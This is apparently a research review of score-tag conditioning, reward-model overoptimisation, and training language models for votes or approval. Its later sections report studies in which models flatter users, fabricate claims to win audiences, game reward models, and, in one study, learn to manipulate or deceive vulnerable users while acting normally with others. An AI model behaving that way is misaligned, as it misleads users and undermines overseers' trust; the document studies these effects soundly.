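*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* tested two-valued tags. The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2) from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. They put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" before nearly every sentence of prose or line of code, based on an automatic score. Depending on the task, the scorer was a classifier that estimated how likely the text was to be toxic, or a program that counted either pieces of personal information, such as names and phone numbers, or breaches of the style guide for Python code. To generate text, the researchers supplied the marker for "good" and blocked the one for "bad".

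These scores measure the absence of a fault rather than the quality of a text. In the toxicity task, a sentence counted as good if the classifier put its probability of being toxic at about 0.06% or less. In the other two tasks, a sentence or line counted as good only if the scorer found no fault. Requesting the highest possible score is extreme only if few examples reach it, and this score isn't rare or strange, since any sentence that names no person, place or organisation can get it.

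The tags reduced average toxicity from 0.0141 for an ordinary model to 0.0011 for the tagged one. The tagged models were also slightly better at predicting the last word of a passage. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the toxicity-tagged model averaged 71.4 and the ordinary one 72.1, a difference within the variation between runs. The tagged models' samples were somewhat less varied.

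Tagging hurt performance more clearly on code. Asking for good lines made the code tidier, but the tagged model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one. This result is consistent with style being a poor proxy for working code, though the test itself may explain part of the gap. In training, a marker came before almost every line, while in this test the researchers supplied one at the start and blocked the rest. Methods that used the same style scores without markers also solved fewer problems than the ordinary model, so the markers can't explain the whole gap.

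The rest of the prompt can also outweigh a tag. The researchers used another language model to search for prompts that would bring out each fault. For toxicity, the worst prompt they found produced an average score of 0.96 from the ordinary model and 0.16 from the tagged one. For personal information, the tagged model leaked far less on average, but its worst prompt, a list of made-up email addresses, produced more leakage than any prompt found for the ordinary model. A list of five addresses is strong evidence that a sixth comes next, and the "good" tag did not outweigh that evidence.

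Tags also worked better when they were used from the start of training. On personal information, the model trained with tags throughout scored 0.0013 (lower is better), compared with 0.0018 for the model trained with them from the halfway point and 0.0023 for the one trained with them for only the last tenth. Tags added by fine-tuning, as in the Reddit project, may therefore have a weaker effect.

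The researchers also trained separate models with stricter and looser definitions of "good". They chose the thresholds described above by comparing the models' fault scores and their divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. For two of the three tasks, they chose the strictest possible threshold. This comparison is useful for deciding how to define a tag, but it does not test what happens when one model is given ever higher requests. The samples were also not judged by people. Divergence from GPT-3 detects gross failures such as repetition, but would probably miss a model that wrote fluent, inoffensive and slightly worse prose.

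### The top fifth of a model's own text

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) used more levels and had people judge the output. The method starts with a trained model, which writes continuations of 85,000 prompts. It ranks the continuations with a scorer and splits them into equal groups, each with its own tag. The model then trains on all the groups, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Next, it writes new continuations under the top tag, and the method adds these to the pool and ranks everything again.

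The toxicity experiment used five groups and scored text with Perspective, a Google service that rates how rude or disrespectful a comment is. The original model, GPT-2 large, wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of test prompts. Under the top tag, this fell to 3.5%. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a larger model predicts the text, rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. Human judges compared pairs of continuations, one from each model, and found the tagged model's less toxic in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%. They also preferred the tagged model's more often for fluency (26% to 19%) and for staying on topic (22% to 14%).

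Another experiment used eight groups and scored texts for variety, based on how rarely they repeated the same two, three or four words in a row. A string of random words would get a perfect score, but the models scored far too low for this flaw to matter. The original model repeated itself so much that it scored 0.04 out of 1, and the tagged model reached only 0.35. Over that range, less repetition meant better text, and the average overall rating from human judges rose from 1.96 to 2.77.

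Lu and colleagues also varied the number of groups in the toxicity task from three to nine, which changed the request from the top third of the data to the top ninth. The output became less toxic, but the language got slightly worse. This result is the closest in these studies to the trade-off that theory predicts, but language quality was measured automatically, and a ninth is still a large share of the data.

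Lu and colleagues got a much larger effect by discarding the lower groups and training only on the best fifth. The chance of a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%, but perplexity rose from 12.7 to 21.9, and the proportion of distinct word pairs fell from 0.79 to 0.43. With unlimited data and a single round of training, the two methods should produce the same text, because both are meant to imitate the top fifth. Lu and colleagues suspect that the model trained only on the top fifth overfitted. If so, training on the lower groups helped the model learn to write, even though it was never asked to produce text like theirs.

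### What a coarse tag hides

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), a thesis that includes the study of good and bad markers, treats alignment in general as conditioning, with the trained model as the prior and human preferences as the evidence. A coarse tag is weak evidence, because conditioning on a tag that covers a fifth of the data can make a fault at most five times as common as before.

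In the invented forum with 1% sensational posts, a tag for the top fifth by score can look reassuring. Only 1.7% of posts in that fifth are sensational, and average quality is 0.96, well above the forum's average. Posts that score above 6, nearly all of them sensational, make up only about one in 840 of that fifth, so someone who read a few hundred samples would probably see none. They would correctly conclude that the top tag works, but they would not know what a request for the top one in 4,000 would return.

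More score tags would reveal the problem only if there were enough data. To isolate the top one in 4,200 continuations with equal groups, a developer would need 4,200 tags, and the 85,000 continuations in *Quark*'s first round would provide about 20 examples per tag.

*Quark* becomes more extreme than its five tags suggest, because the model keeps adding its own best attempts to the pool. If each round replaced the whole pool and the model learned perfectly, the second round would aim for the top fifth of the top fifth, or 4% of the original distribution, and the fifth round for the top 0.03%. The real method moves more slowly because it keeps the old texts and penalises drift, but by the end the top tag still refers to text that the original model would have written less than a fifth of the time. The good ratings from human judges are therefore slightly stronger evidence than the number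 of tags implies. The repeated training also makes the method partly a form of reinforcement learning, which is how Lu and colleagues describe it.

### A reward of 5.0

A tag that holds a number has no such built-in limit. In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained an eight-billion-parameter model on about 100,000 instructions and answers. They scored each answer with a reward model, rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrote the number into the prompt just before the answer. For their evaluation they requested a score of 5.0, although most training scores lay between −2.5 and 2.5.

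A score of 5.0 was an extreme request. If the scores were normally distributed, one answer in 3.5 million would reach it, so a dataset of 100,000 would probably contain none. The actual distribution may have had a longer tail, but the model had at most a few such examples to learn from.

It still did well. The table gives GPT-4's average ratings, out of 10, for answers to 160 prompts from two test sets, and each method's computing time.

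| Training method | Vicuna prompts | MT-Bench prompts | Average | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.62 | 6.29 | 6.45 | – |
| Fine-tuning on above-average answers only | 6.33 | 5.78 | 6.05 | 27.5 |
| Fine-tuning with more weight on high-reward answers | 5.93 | 5.31 | 5.62 | 64 |
| Score tag, with 5.0 requested | 7.65 | 6.47 | 7.06 | 65 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.42 | 6.62 | 7.02 | 730 |

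The researchers also ranked the answers by hand, and again placed the tagged model about level with reinforcement learning and ahead of the other methods. Requesting an extreme score therefore does not always produce strange or poor text.

The data may be part of the explanation. The answers came from public instruction datasets, hand-written examples and GPT-3.5 output, so the highest-scoring ones probably included no counterpart to the viral joke or the shocking story. The network may also have treated 5.0 as "very high" and responded much as it would have to 2.5.

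The study can't settle this because it gives no ratings for answers at milder targets. Hu and colleagues state that 5.0 was a better choice but give no figures. They print answers to one question, about time management, at three settings. The model produced a list of sensible tips at 5.0, a vague question at 0, and a garbled request for Python code at −5.0. The example shows that the number affected the model's output, but comparing 5.0 with 2.5 would have been far more informative than comparing it with −5.0.

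A more serious weakness is that the judges' criteria were much the same as the reward model's. The researchers ranked the answers by hand for richness of content, clarity and friendliness, but not truthfulness. GPT-4 was told to consider helpfulness, relevance and detail. If the reward model favoured long, confident answers whether or not they were true, these judges could easily have shared that bias.

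One of the printed answers suggests that this concern is justified. Asked how many text messages people send worldwide in a minute, the tagged model answered 200 million and credited a report by the International Telecommunication Union. It added that there were 7.7 billion mobile subscribers, and that the number was growing by 104.4 million a month and would reach 8.6 billion by 2026. At that rate, it would reach 8.6 billion in about nine months. The model trained by reinforcement learning cited a different source for a figure of 70 billion messages a day, or about 49 million a minute. At least one of the two answers must be badly wrong. GPT-4 gave the tagged model's answer 9 out of 10 and praised its detail.

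This resembles the invented experience in Gwern's example of highly voted comments. The model trained by reinforcement learning also cited sources it had no way to consult, so the fault isn't specific to score tags. A single example doesn't show how often the fault occurs, or whether it would occur less at a target of 2.5.

### Ratings of problems, programs and products

Programs are easier to judge than prose because a computer can run them. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a DeepMind system trained on people's entries to programming contests. Each training example began with labels, including whether the solution was correct and how difficult the problem was on a scale from 800 to 3500. The correctness and difficulty labels have very different effects.

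The correctness label describes what the user wants. It is also a mild request, because between a quarter and a half of the training solutions were correct, depending on the language. The researchers had the model write many programs for each problem, discarded those that failed the example tests, and submitted up to ten of the rest. With 1,000 attempts per problem, adding the label and a related training task raised the share of problems solved from 6.8% to 10.6%. With a million attempts, the share rose only from 22.4% to 23.2%, a difference within the margin of error. The label is less necessary with that many attempts because the tests can pick out the good ones.

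As a check, the researchers also asked the model for incorrect solutions. It then solved fewer problems with its ten submissions, but was about as likely as before to have a correct program among all its attempts. They suggest it was writing more programs that pass the example tests but fail the hidden ones. That would fit the label's use in training, since a contestant's wrong entry is usually a serious attempt with a mistake in it.

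The difficulty rating describes the problem rather than the solution, so a rating of 3500 is not a mark of excellence. Asking for a harder rating generally led to fewer solved problems than asking for an easier one. The experiment varied the number in the prompt up to the top of its scale and tested the results objectively, but it provides little evidence about Goodhart's law because nobody had offered the rating as a measure of quality. The top of the scale was also not especially rare, since about 7% of the problems in the validation and test sets had ratings of 3200 or more.

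The best rating to request also depended on the task. High ratings worked relatively better on hard problems and hurt performance more on easy ones, as one would expect if the rating influenced what sort of program the model wrote. Choosing a random rating for each attempt worked about as well as any fixed value, which was useful because contestants cannot see a problem's rating during a contest. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* suggests that random ratings help by making the attempts more varied. Low ratings may also have led to slower programs, which the tests often failed to catch.

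Star ratings in reviews are similarly ambiguous. Keskar and colleagues trained CTRL with labels that include review stars, and Lu and colleagues compared it, among other systems, with *Quark* in a test of sentiment. With its labels set for positive text, CTRL continued neutral prompts positively 62% of the time, compared with 50% for unguided GPT-2 and 95% for *Quark*. The test measured only sentiment, so it gives no evidence about whether a five-star label produces better writing.

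### The missing experiment

None of these studies had people judge a model's text as its score tag rose from an ordinary value to an extreme one. The Reddit project came close, but it printed only one sample per setting. So the direct evidence for text consists of mild requests that worked and one extreme request that also worked but wasn't compared with a milder one. The models were small or are now several years old, and a newer one might respond differently to an implausible number.

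An experiment to test this would not be very expensive. A developer could take a million forum posts, write the exact vote count above each, and fine-tune a model on them. The developer would then request posts with the median count, the counts that mark the top 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%, and ten times the highest count in the data. Readers who didn't know the requested count would rate each post for usefulness and check its factual claims. With 400 posts at each level and a standard deviation of about one point in the ratings, each average would have a standard error of 0.05, which is small enough to detect a fall in quality like the one just past the best cutoff in the invented forum.

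Half of the posts should have a fixed title, so that readers can compare treatments of the same subject. For the other half, the model should choose the subject, because a fixed title would hide a shift from explanations to shocking stories. Training the model several times would also be worthwhile, since each trained network may respond differently to an unseen score.

The readers should also rate real posts with the same vote counts, mixed in with the generated ones. If both kinds get worse as vote counts approach the top, votes are a poor guide to quality at that level. If only the generated posts get worse, the likely causes are too few examples, extrapolation, or claims that the model cannot back up. A million posts would include only 100 in the top 0.01%, so the comparison would be least precise there, and there would be no real posts to compare at the final target.

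## Language models selected or trained for votes and approval

Most research on high-scoring text uses best-of-n sampling or further training instead of a score tag. These studies show what kind of text scores well, but they give only indirect evidence of what a model trained with score tags would write if a user requested a high score.

For best-of-n, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use a formula that makes the link precise. Let Q(u) be the average quality of a model's answers at quantile u of the score, so that Q(0.99) describes answers at the 99th percentile for their prompt. The average quality of the answer that best-of-n keeps is then

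$$V_n = \int_0^1 Q(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

A tagged model that had learned perfectly from the same answers would return answers of quality Q(u) when asked for the score at quantile u. The quality of best-of-n is an average of Q, with most of the weight on roughly the top 1/n of answers. Gui and colleagues prove that this average can fall as n grows only if Q falls somewhere. So if best-of-n gets worse as n grows, asking the tagged model for some high score would also return worse answers than asking for a lower one.

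A best-of-n curve that keeps rising is less informative, because with n = 32, the top 0.1% of answers could all be terrible and lower the average by only about 3% of the quality range.

### Scores from a reward model

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the experiment that later work builds on. Human ratings at every level of selection would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters replaced the human raters. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of the pairs. They then used a small model's score to select answers or train a language model, and checked the results with the gold model.

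The small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β depend on the small reward model. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. That is a divergence of about 10, slightly more than a request for the top 0.01%.

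According to the formula, the gold score returns to its starting level when the divergence is four times its value at the peak. Because divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, the score can fall very slowly as n increases. If the score peaked at n = 147, for example, selection would still beat a random choice until n reached about 24 million.

Larger reward models and more data gave higher peaks in the gold score and smaller declines. In the simple model with normal, independent errors, the gold score could only have risen. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

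They also compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning. At equal scores from the small reward model, the two methods had similar gold scores, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. This gives little support to the claim in *Take 13* that reinforcement learning exploits a scorer's errors more, at least over the range of scores both methods reached.

The gold model was trained on human preferences, so the experiment counts any mistake the raters made as correct and measures only the errors that the small model added. A tag that records real votes has only the voters' own errors.

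Gao and colleagues also suggested, in a footnote, requesting different scores from a Decision Transformer and measuring the gold score it achieves for each. They did not run this test, which is close to the experiment still missing for text.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar pattern in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements to measure quality.

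### When best-of-n gets worse

Newer studies often check whether an answer is correct instead of using a gold model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a three-billion-parameter Llama model write up to 512 answers to each problem and had a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project pick one.

| Test | Best accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
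| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The language model did not change between the columns, so stricter selection by the reward model must have caused the decline. To test why, Yu and colleagues trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and treated a large prediction error as a sign that an answer was unusual. When they lowered the scores of unusual answers, accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 rose from 71.5% to 81.1%. This suggests that the reward model had been overrating unusual answers and giving them its top scores.

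Gui and colleagues found such declines much less often. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt, the few failures were all in code generation. They also had a Qwen model write 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no decline was statistically reliable.

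One reward model failed on MATH-500 when it was given the answers without the questions. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and had dropped by six percentage points at n = 256. The top 1% of answers by this score were 3.1 points less accurate than the average answer, compared with 5.4 points more accurate when the model was also given the question. A perfectly trained tagged model asked for the top 1% of the faulty score would therefore have been less accurate than one not asked for any particular score.

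Both studies used GSM8K, so the task alone can't explain why only one found a decline. They used different language models and reward models. Developers therefore need to test the particular score they plan to use, with enough answers to cover the most extreme request they will allow.

More preference data lets a developer select more strictly, but the benefit grows slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. They trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. This peak grew roughly in line with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6.

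Their theory gives a reason. They treat selection as a choice among items of normally distributed quality, and prove that the average gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of quality, K is the permitted divergence and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further divergence cannot raise the limit. In this model, ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of divergence, the difference between requesting the top 10% and the top 1%.

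### Training for Reddit votes

The closest study to the forum example is *KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026), which trained models to write comments that Reddit users would upvote. Scott and Roberts collected about 400,000 comments on 80,000 posts from 14,000 communities, and labelled a comment as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it replied to. A one-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict this label from the conversation, and could tell a rewarding comment from an unrewarding one about 75% of the time.

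Scott and Roberts then used reinforcement learning to train six language models to score highly on the reward model. They trained one version of each model on ordinary chat prompts and another on Reddit conversations. The table compares these versions with the original models.

| Measure | Trained on chat prompts | Trained on Reddit conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising humour | Better in 6 of 6 | Better in 6 of 6 |
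| Recognising sentiment | Better in 5, worse in 1 | Better in 1, worse in 4, equal in 1 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | Worse in 6 of 6 | Worse in 6 of 6 |
| Resisting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | Worse in 6 of 6 | Better in 3, worse in 3 |
| Toxicity | Lower in 5, higher in 1 | Lower in 3, higher in 3 |
| Sycophancy | Lower in 5, higher in 1 | Lower in 2, higher in 4 |

The gains in humour were small, between 0.001 and 0.029 on a scale where every original model scored close to 0.5. The losses in general knowledge were also small, at most 0.03. The humour test measured how well the models recognised humour, so it doesn't show that they wrote funnier comments.

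According to the abstract, factuality fell in all conditions, but the paper's results on misconceptions are mixed. All three Pythia models improved on TruthfulQA after training on Reddit conversations. Two of them, one fourteen times the size of the other, started with very different scores and ended with almost identical ones. That looks more like a change in the form of their output than a gain in truthfulness.

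Scott and Roberts still have a good argument that the reward contributed to the loss of accuracy. All six versions trained on chat prompts did worse on both factual tests, even though their reinforcement learning included no Reddit text. However, training for an unrelated reward might have reduced accuracy similarly, and the experiment has no control for this.

The karma label also didn't separate well-received replies from extremely popular ones. A reply to a comment with 1,000 votes counted as rewarding at 400 votes, and would have had the same label at 50,000. The study therefore tested training for a good reception, and can't show what happens at extremely high vote counts.

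Predicting karma more accurately did not make a reward model better for training. Scott and Roberts built a second reward model that also took the community's name and the time of posting as input, which raised the F1 score, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 0.717 to 0.752. They used it to train two of the language models. Falcon 1B did worse than the original on humour, toxicity and sycophancy, whereas training with the text-only reward model had improved all three. Pythia 1B's results were mixed: humour was slightly worse, but toxicity and sycophancy were lower.

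They suspect that the extra information gave the reward model shortcuts. A comment's community strongly predicts its votes, but a language model can't improve its writing by learning that. With a score tag, the same information could be useful if the developer supplied it separately. A model given both the community and the score would be less likely to treat the habits of popular communities as signs of good writing.

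### Writing for a simulated audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts that an audience would prefer. Each model wrote two versions from the same source, such as a product description or news article. A language model simulated 20 people with different personalities, who chose between the versions. The simpler of the two training methods was to fine-tune the model on the winning versions.

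This method is close to using a two-valued tag, because the model imitates only the texts that won. The table gives each trained model's win rate against its original version and the share of texts that another language model flagged for misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.1% | 0.9% | 1.4% |
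| Sales | Llama | 56.3% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 52.4% | 5.7% | 7.0% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 55.4% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.8% | 7.8% | 6.6% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, despite instructions in the prompts to stay truthful. With the second method, which also trained the model to predict the audience's comments, Qwen's rate of disinformation in social media posts rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, while Llama's fell to 5.5%.

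The audience saw only the finished texts, so a made-up detail could win votes as easily as a true one. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description never mentioned the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

The audience's preferences can't explain all of these results, though. Qwen's sales pitches became no more persuasive, yet the share with misrepresentations rose by more than half. Its rate of false social media posts also rose too much. Choosing the winner of two texts can at most double the frequency of a fault, and only if the faulty text wins every time. Imitating the winners perfectly could therefore have raised Qwen's rate to at most 3.3%, but the observed rate was 4.0%. With about 1,000 posts per test, chance might account for the excess, but false posts are unlikely to have won nearly every comparison. Fine-tuning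 itself probably made the model less accurate. Testing a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen posts would have helped to separate this effect from that of the audience's preferences.

El and Zou also tested whether real people had the same preferences as the simulated audience. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales texts to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This supports the result on persuasion but doesn't test whether people were responding to the false claims.

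### Training on popular posts

A developer might try to get popular writing by training only on popular posts. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects a model's other abilities. They continued training four language models on Twitter posts. One group of models trained on short posts with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total, a level that about 3% of posts reached. The other group trained on long posts with no such reactions. Both groups were then briefly trained to follow instructions in the same way.

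On a test of school science questions that asked for step-by-step reasoning, a Llama model scored 57.2% after training on the short popular posts and 72.1% after training on the long unpopular ones. Without training on either, it scored 77.2%. Training on mixtures of the two gave scores in between, and a mixture with 20% popular posts scored almost as high as the unpopular posts alone.

The main comparison changes length and popularity together, so Xing and colleagues also tested each one separately. Selecting by popularity alone gave 54.1% for popular posts and 70.7% for unpopular ones. Selecting by length alone gave 65.2% and 75.2%. Popularity therefore had the larger effect on reasoning, but length mattered more for finding information in long documents.

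Most of the wrong answers came from models that answered without reasoning first. Training on posts that contain little reasoning could plausibly cause this, but it isn't clear why popular posts would do more damage than unpopular ones when the researchers did not select by length.

The study measures general ability after training, not how well the models write posts. It also leaves out unpopular text, which training a tagged model would include and which seemed to help in *Quark*. Still, a tagged model might skip its reasoning when asked a science question under a tag for 500 likes, because it would have learned that posts with that tag rarely contain step-by-step reasoning.

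### Approval from the person being answered

Upvotes come mostly from other readers, whereas a chatbot's ratings often come from the person it has just answered. That person may reward flattery more than a bystander would.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined human comparisons of chatbot answers and found that agreement with the user's stated beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Both people and reward models sometimes ranked a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Selecting answers with a reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

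In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues had people discuss personal conflicts with chatbots. Those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. If a developer trained a model on such conversations tagged with user ratings, requesting the top rating would favour answers that left people worse off.

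In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (ICLR 2025), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models directly on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to manipulate or deceive users whose approval they could win that way. This happened even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, because the models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. Training on this feedback was the only change made to the starting model, so the experiment is good evidence that the feedback caused the behaviour. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers decided how the vulnerable ones would respond.

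Conditioning on a top-rating tag could produce the same pattern without any search for weak points. If vulnerable users gave top ratings to harmful encouragement, a model that had learned the data perfectly would write such encouragement when given both the tag and signs of a vulnerable user. An average over all users would hide most of the harm.

### Cases from deployed systems

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that made it noticeably more flattering. The company began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

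Before release, the update did well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users, although some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The trials measured approval, so a model that flattered people could pass them. OpenAI changed several things at once and didn't report how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

Another case that month involved LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, which took second place with long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. Meta had described this version as optimised for conversation, but the model it released to the public was different and later ranked far lower. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental version for human preference.

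The gap between the two rankings shows that a developer can gain many places with a version tuned for visitors' votes. The leaderboard measured only visitors' preferences, so the gap doesn't show that the experimental version's answers were worse. Meta did not publish enough about the tuning for outsiders to tell which change raised the score.

Behaviour that looks like it came from training for approval can have another cause. In March 2026, users complained that several GPT-5 models were adding clickbait to their answers, and some blamed reinforcement learning. *Engagement Bait Is (Probably) A System-Prompt Phenomenon* argues that the cause was the system prompt, the instructions a company places before a user's conversation.

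The post's author asked GPT-5 models "How can I rake my yard?", a question known to bring out clickbait, 450 times without a system prompt. None of the answers contained clickbait, and neither did another 864 answers to varied questions from eight models by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. On ChatGPT's website, the clickbait seemed to appear in several models at the same time. The author could still reproduce it on March 16 but not on March 17. A change to shared instructions would explain this timing better than separate training of each model.

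The author did not have the website's system prompt to test, so the explanation remains an inference. The author acknowledges that training may also have made the models unusually ready to write clickbait when an instruction prompted it. Even without a system prompt, GPT-5.4 mini offered to do extra work in 71% of its answers, compared with 6% for Gemini 3 Flash. These offers may be useful, and the author counts them separately from clickbait, but training could have encouraged them.

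## Image generators given quality tags

Researchers have run an experiment on image generators that is close to the one still missing for text. They trained a generator to accept a numerical quality score, requested scores from near the bottom of the data to near the top, and had people judge the results. Independent developers have also released image models with score tags built in. Users of those models have many opinions about the tags but have made almost no measurements.

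### A quality score for SDXL

*IQA-Adapter* (Abud, Lavrushkin and colleagues, 2024) adds a score as an input to SDXL, an openly available image generator. SDXL is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some at each step (35 steps in this study) until a picture remains. Attention layers bring the user's prompt into every step.

The scores came from automatic quality models, which are networks trained on people's ratings of images. Some rate technical quality, such as sharpness, and others rate aesthetic appeal. The researchers scored about three million captioned images and rescaled the scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A small added network turns a score into two extra tokens, which have their own attention layers:

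$$\text{output} = \text{Attention}(Z, \text{prompt}) + \lambda \times \text{Attention}(Z, \text{score})$$

Here Z stands for the features of the unfinished picture, and λ sets the strength of the added parts, which the researchers call the adapter. They normally set λ to 0.5. Training changed only the adapter and, as with text tags, worked by imitation. The model learned to predict the noise in both good and bad images, given the caption and the score.

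For the main test, the researchers requested the score at the 99th percentile of the training data. About 30,000 of the three million images score at least that high, so the network didn't have to extrapolate beyond the scores it had seen. Compared with plain SDXL, the adapters raised quality scores by 7% to 9% on average, and the best versions by about 10%. Scores from quality models that an adapter had never trained on rose about as much as the requested score, which indicates that the adapter had learned not just the quirks of a single scorer but features that other scorers also reward.

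Abud and colleagues point out that most of the quality models learned from real images and often miss faults peculiar to generated ones, such as distorted limbs. They therefore also asked 1,017 people to compare pictures made from 300 prompts. The adapter tested was trained on one technical score (TOPIQ) and one aesthetic score (LAION-Aesthetics). Pictures requested at the 99th percentile beat plain SDXL's in 60% of pairs and lost in 32%. They also did better overall than pictures requested at the 50th percentile, which did better than those at the 1st.

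This is better evidence than the text studies offer, because people compared images that the same model generated at several requested scores. But the judges were told to consider clarity, contrast, brightness and colour saturation. TOPIQ gives higher scores to sharp pictures and LAION-Aesthetics to saturated ones, so the judges were partly looking for qualities the adapter had learned to produce. They were also told to watch for extra fingers, which the quality models tend to miss. They didn't see the prompts, so they could prefer a more attractive picture that didn't show what the prompt asked for.

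### From the 1st percentile to the 99th

The researchers also measured the quality scores of pictures requested at many percentiles. The average score rose with the requested percentile and passed plain SDXL's at around the 50th. Scores fell sharply below the 25th percentile, where the pictures showed blur and compression damage. Pictures requested at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles were more alike than those at any other levels.

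The results show no sign of the reversal seen in the invented forum, where average quality peaked at about the top 1%, but the test wasn't designed to find one. People judged only the 1st, 50th and 99th percentiles, and nobody requested the top 0.1%, which would still have included about 3,000 training images.

For one adapter, trained on LAION-Aesthetics alone, requesting a higher score had no significant effect on the LAION-Aesthetics score of the output. The researchers suspect that the cause was the last stage of training, which used 170,000 images with aesthetic scores above 6.5. If those images all had similar scores, training would have done little to make the model use the number.

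Adapters also learned accidental associations. A request for a low aesthetic score sometimes produced a watermark, probably because the training data included watermarked stock photographs with low scores. The Reddit posts that thanked readers for their feedback reflect the same kind of accidental association.

### Optimising the score directly

The same study tried a more direct way to raise the score. At each step of generation, a program calculated how to change the unfinished picture so that a quality model would rate it higher, and adjusted it in that direction. The chosen score rose, but most of the other scores fell.

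Direct optimisation against some quality models spread grid patterns across the image. With TOPIQ as the target, it added new objects that drew the scorer's attention away from the subject. In a second study reported in *IQA-Adapter*, more than 850 people compared nine methods on 50 prompts and liked direct optimisation least. The adapter beat plain SDXL and most of the other methods, but lost slightly to DiffusionDPO, a version of SDXL trained on human preferences.

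This supports the argument in *Take 13* that conditioning exploits a scorer's errors less than optimisation does. The adapter was trained on the scorer's scores for existing images, without access to its internals, and none of those images had been designed to fool the scorer. But the researchers did not compare the two methods at equal scores, as Gao and colleagues did for text. DiffusionDPO's good result also suggests that optimisation does less damage when it uses people's preferences instead of the internals of one metric.

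The table compares several of the methods on variety and on following the prompt. The first two columns use FID, which measures how much the statistics of generated pictures differ from those of real ones, so a lower score means a closer match. The Inception Score is higher when a classifier recognises clear objects of many kinds. The composition test checks whether a picture has the right objects in the right numbers, colours and positions.

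| Method | FID, all real images | FID, best-rated tenth of real images | Inception Score | Composition test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SDXL | 19.9 | 28.4 | 39.4 | 56.3% |
| Adapter (TOPIQ and LAION-Aesthetics) | 21.4 | 28.4 | 36.9 | 55.3% |
| Adapter (LAION-Aesthetics only) | 23.9 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 53.6% |
| Quality words given extra weight in the prompt | 24.1 | 30.5 | 38.4 | 55.9% |
| DiffusionDPO | 29.6 | 38.9 | 36.9 | 59.6% |
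| Direct optimisation of one quality score | 25.0 | 35.8 | 33.3 | 51.6% |

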